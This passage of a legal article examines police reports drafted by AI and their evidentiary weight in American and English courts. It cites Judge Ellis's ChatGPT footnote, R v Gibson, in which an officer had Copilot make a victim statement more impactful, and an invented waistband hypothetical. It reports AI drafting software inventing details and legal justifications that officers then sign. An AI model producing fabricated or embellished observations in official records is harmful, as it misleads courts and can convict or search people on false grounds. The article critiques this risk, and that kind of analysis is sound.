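Mary Fan, a law professor who reviewed an early version of the article for Jotwell in 2025, highlights Ferguson's examples of timing and detail. Whether a search was lawful can depend on which of two events came first, and a model's wording can blur or reverse their order. A detail that the model adds because it is typical of such cases can hide the officer's lack of probable cause.

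Ferguson also argues that paperwork restrains the police, because an officer who faces an hour of writing may decide that a minor arrest isn't worth it. Software that removes this burden could then lead to more arrests. That depends on the software saving time, however, and the Manchester trial found no clear saving.

Fan raises the objection that officers were copying and pasting long before AI. Defence lawyers and prosecutors read report after report in which only the names, dates and a few details change. Ferguson accepts that much report writing is already little more than filling in forms, but maintains that writing a report and putting one's name to it still matter.

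The law has never required officers to compose their own sentences. But dictation is a weak comparison to AI drafting, because an officer who dictates supplies the facts and someone else only types them. Boilerplate is closer, since an officer may sign a stock phrase such as "made a furtive movement" without thinking about whether it fits. A lawyer can expose boilerplate, however, by showing that the officer used the same phrase in 40 other reports. A model writes a new sentence for each case, so the details it invents look like observations. The long use of boilerplate also doesn't show that signatures protected anyone from it.

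In a later article for general readers, Ferguson calls for more states to pass laws like those in Utah and California, but warns that such laws may not be enough unless courts, legal experts and defence lawyers examine the technology critically.

### What judges have said so far

The best-known American judicial comment on AI-drafted reports concerns a public chatbot, ChatGPT. In November 2025, Judge Sara Ellis of the federal court in Chicago published an opinion on immigration agents' use of force against protesters and journalists. In a footnote, she described body camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write a narrative for a report from a brief sentence and several images. She wrote that if agents used ChatGPT for their use-of-force reports, doing so undermined their credibility and "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

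Her remark was about credibility, and she did not rule on whether an AI-drafted report is admissible. She had extensive footage to compare with the agents' accounts, and had already found that it contradicted many of them. A chatbot given one sentence also has to invent far more than a product that starts from a transcript. The day before her opinion appeared, an appeals court paused her injunction as too broad, for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT.

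In two decisions a year later, the Phoenix commissioner went further in one respect by letting uncertainty about AI authorship affect how much weight he gave the reports. No American appeals court appears to have ruled on whether an officer's signature resolves that uncertainty.

### England, where a signed statement can replace the witness

A signature can do more at an English trial than at an American one, because section 9 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967 allows a signed witness statement to replace live testimony if the other side has received it and does not object. The witness declares that the statement is true to the best of their knowledge and belief, and that they know they can be prosecuted for including anything they know to be false or do not believe to be true. If the defence lawyer misses an invented detail and raises no objection, the court may hear that detail as evidence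 without anyone questioning the witness.

Since the Criminal Justice Act 2003, English courts have also treated a witness's earlier inconsistent statement as evidence of the facts, much as American courts now do under the amended rule. Calder and colleagues note that more than 90% of criminal cases in England and Wales end in the magistrates' courts, where the same people rule on admissibility and decide guilt. If they exclude a passage from a statement, they have to disregard words they may already have read.

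In September 2026 the Court of Appeal criticized a police officer's use of AI in *R v Jerome Gibson*. *AI-generated statements condemned by the Court of Appeal* (Dolan and Hill, 2026) recounts that the officer uploaded a victim's interview transcript to Microsoft Copilot and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". The officer told Copilot to meet the higher harm category for sentencing and to obtain "the highest sentence". Because the statement drew on what the victim had said in the interview, checking each fact against the transcript might not have revealed the problem, which was that the officer had asked the software to make the victim's account more emotional for the judge.

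In August 2026, police leaders told forces in England and Wales to pause some uses of generative AI, including preparing court statements, according to Police Professional's *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (2026). This followed allegations that a Derbyshire detective had used a chatbot to produce paperwork intended to influence charging decisions. Several rape convictions were under review. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the detective is under criminal investigation for perverting the course of justice, an offence that does not require a false oath.

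Some English civil courts require a witness statement to be in the witness's own words. Reed Smith's *AI believe that the facts stated in this witness statement are true* discusses a case in which a court treated statements with caution because it could not be sure they met that requirement. The law firm warns that a court may be unable to tell afterwards whether help with a statement was cosmetic or influenced its substance. Under American adoption rules, courts do not need to make that distinction, because a witness can adopt words that someone else chose.

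### "Reached into his waistband"

A&E Crime + Investigation's *AI Is Appearing On Police Body Cameras* reports that AI systems have invented legal justifications in tests of report drafting, and raises the possibility that an officer could sign a draft that includes a weapon or threat that was never there. A single phrase can introduce a false justification without mentioning a weapon.

In this invented case, an anonymous caller reports a man with a gun on a porch. An officer arrives and sees a man stand up and hitch up his trousers. The officer shouts "What's in your waistband? Don't reach!" and then radios that the man has gone inside. The software, working only from audio, writes that the man "reached into his waistband" and went indoors. The officer reads the draft, signs the report and pastes the sentence into an affidavit for a warrant to search the house.

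The judge who reads the affidavit has no footage. The Supreme Court held in *Florida v. J.L.* (2000) that an anonymous tip about a gun does not by itself justify even stopping and frisking someone. The reach is the only detail in the officer's account that connects this man to a weapon, and it may be enough to persuade the judge. Police find a pistol in a hallway drawer of the house the man shares with a cousin. Because he has a felony conviction, federal prosecutors charge him with illegally possessing the gun.

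Before trial, the defendant's lawyer gets the footage, which shows both of his hands outside his clothes. She also gets the stored first draft, which contains the disputed phrase and so suggests that the officer made an honest mistake. If the officer testifies that the sentence matched their memory, the judge may find that the officer was only negligent and uphold the warrant despite the false sentence. If the audit trail shows that the officer signed a 400-word narrative after 20 seconds, the judge has a reason to find recklessness. A judge who finds recklessness would probably exclude the pistol, because without the phrase the affidavit contains little more than the tip and a man going indoors.

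The result could be different if the officer had frisked the man on the porch and found the pistol on him. The prosecutor would have to justify the frisk by what the officer saw at the time. The software's phrase did not exist then, so the officer would have to explain why a man hitching up his trousers seemed armed and dangerous.

Suppose the warrant survives and the case goes to trial in 2027. The prosecutor has to prove that the pistol belonged to the defendant, not his cousin, so it matters again whether the man reached into his waistband. The report is hearsay, but the officer can reread it and testify that the man did. The lawyer can then play the footage, if the picture is clear enough to show his hands.

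If the officer has watched the footage and testifies instead that the man only touched his trousers, the prosecutor can offer the signed report as an inconsistent statement. Under the amended rule, the jury may accept the report as proof that the man reached for a gun. The lawyer can show the jury the first draft to explain where the report's wording came from. The hearsay rule should not prevent this, because she would not be offering the draft as a true account of what happened.

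The officer may also remember nothing about the man's hands by then. The prosecutor can ask whether the officer reviewed the report while the incident was fresh and whether it was accurate. If the officer says they would not have signed it otherwise, the judge may let the prosecutor read the software's sentence to the jury as the officer's own recollection.
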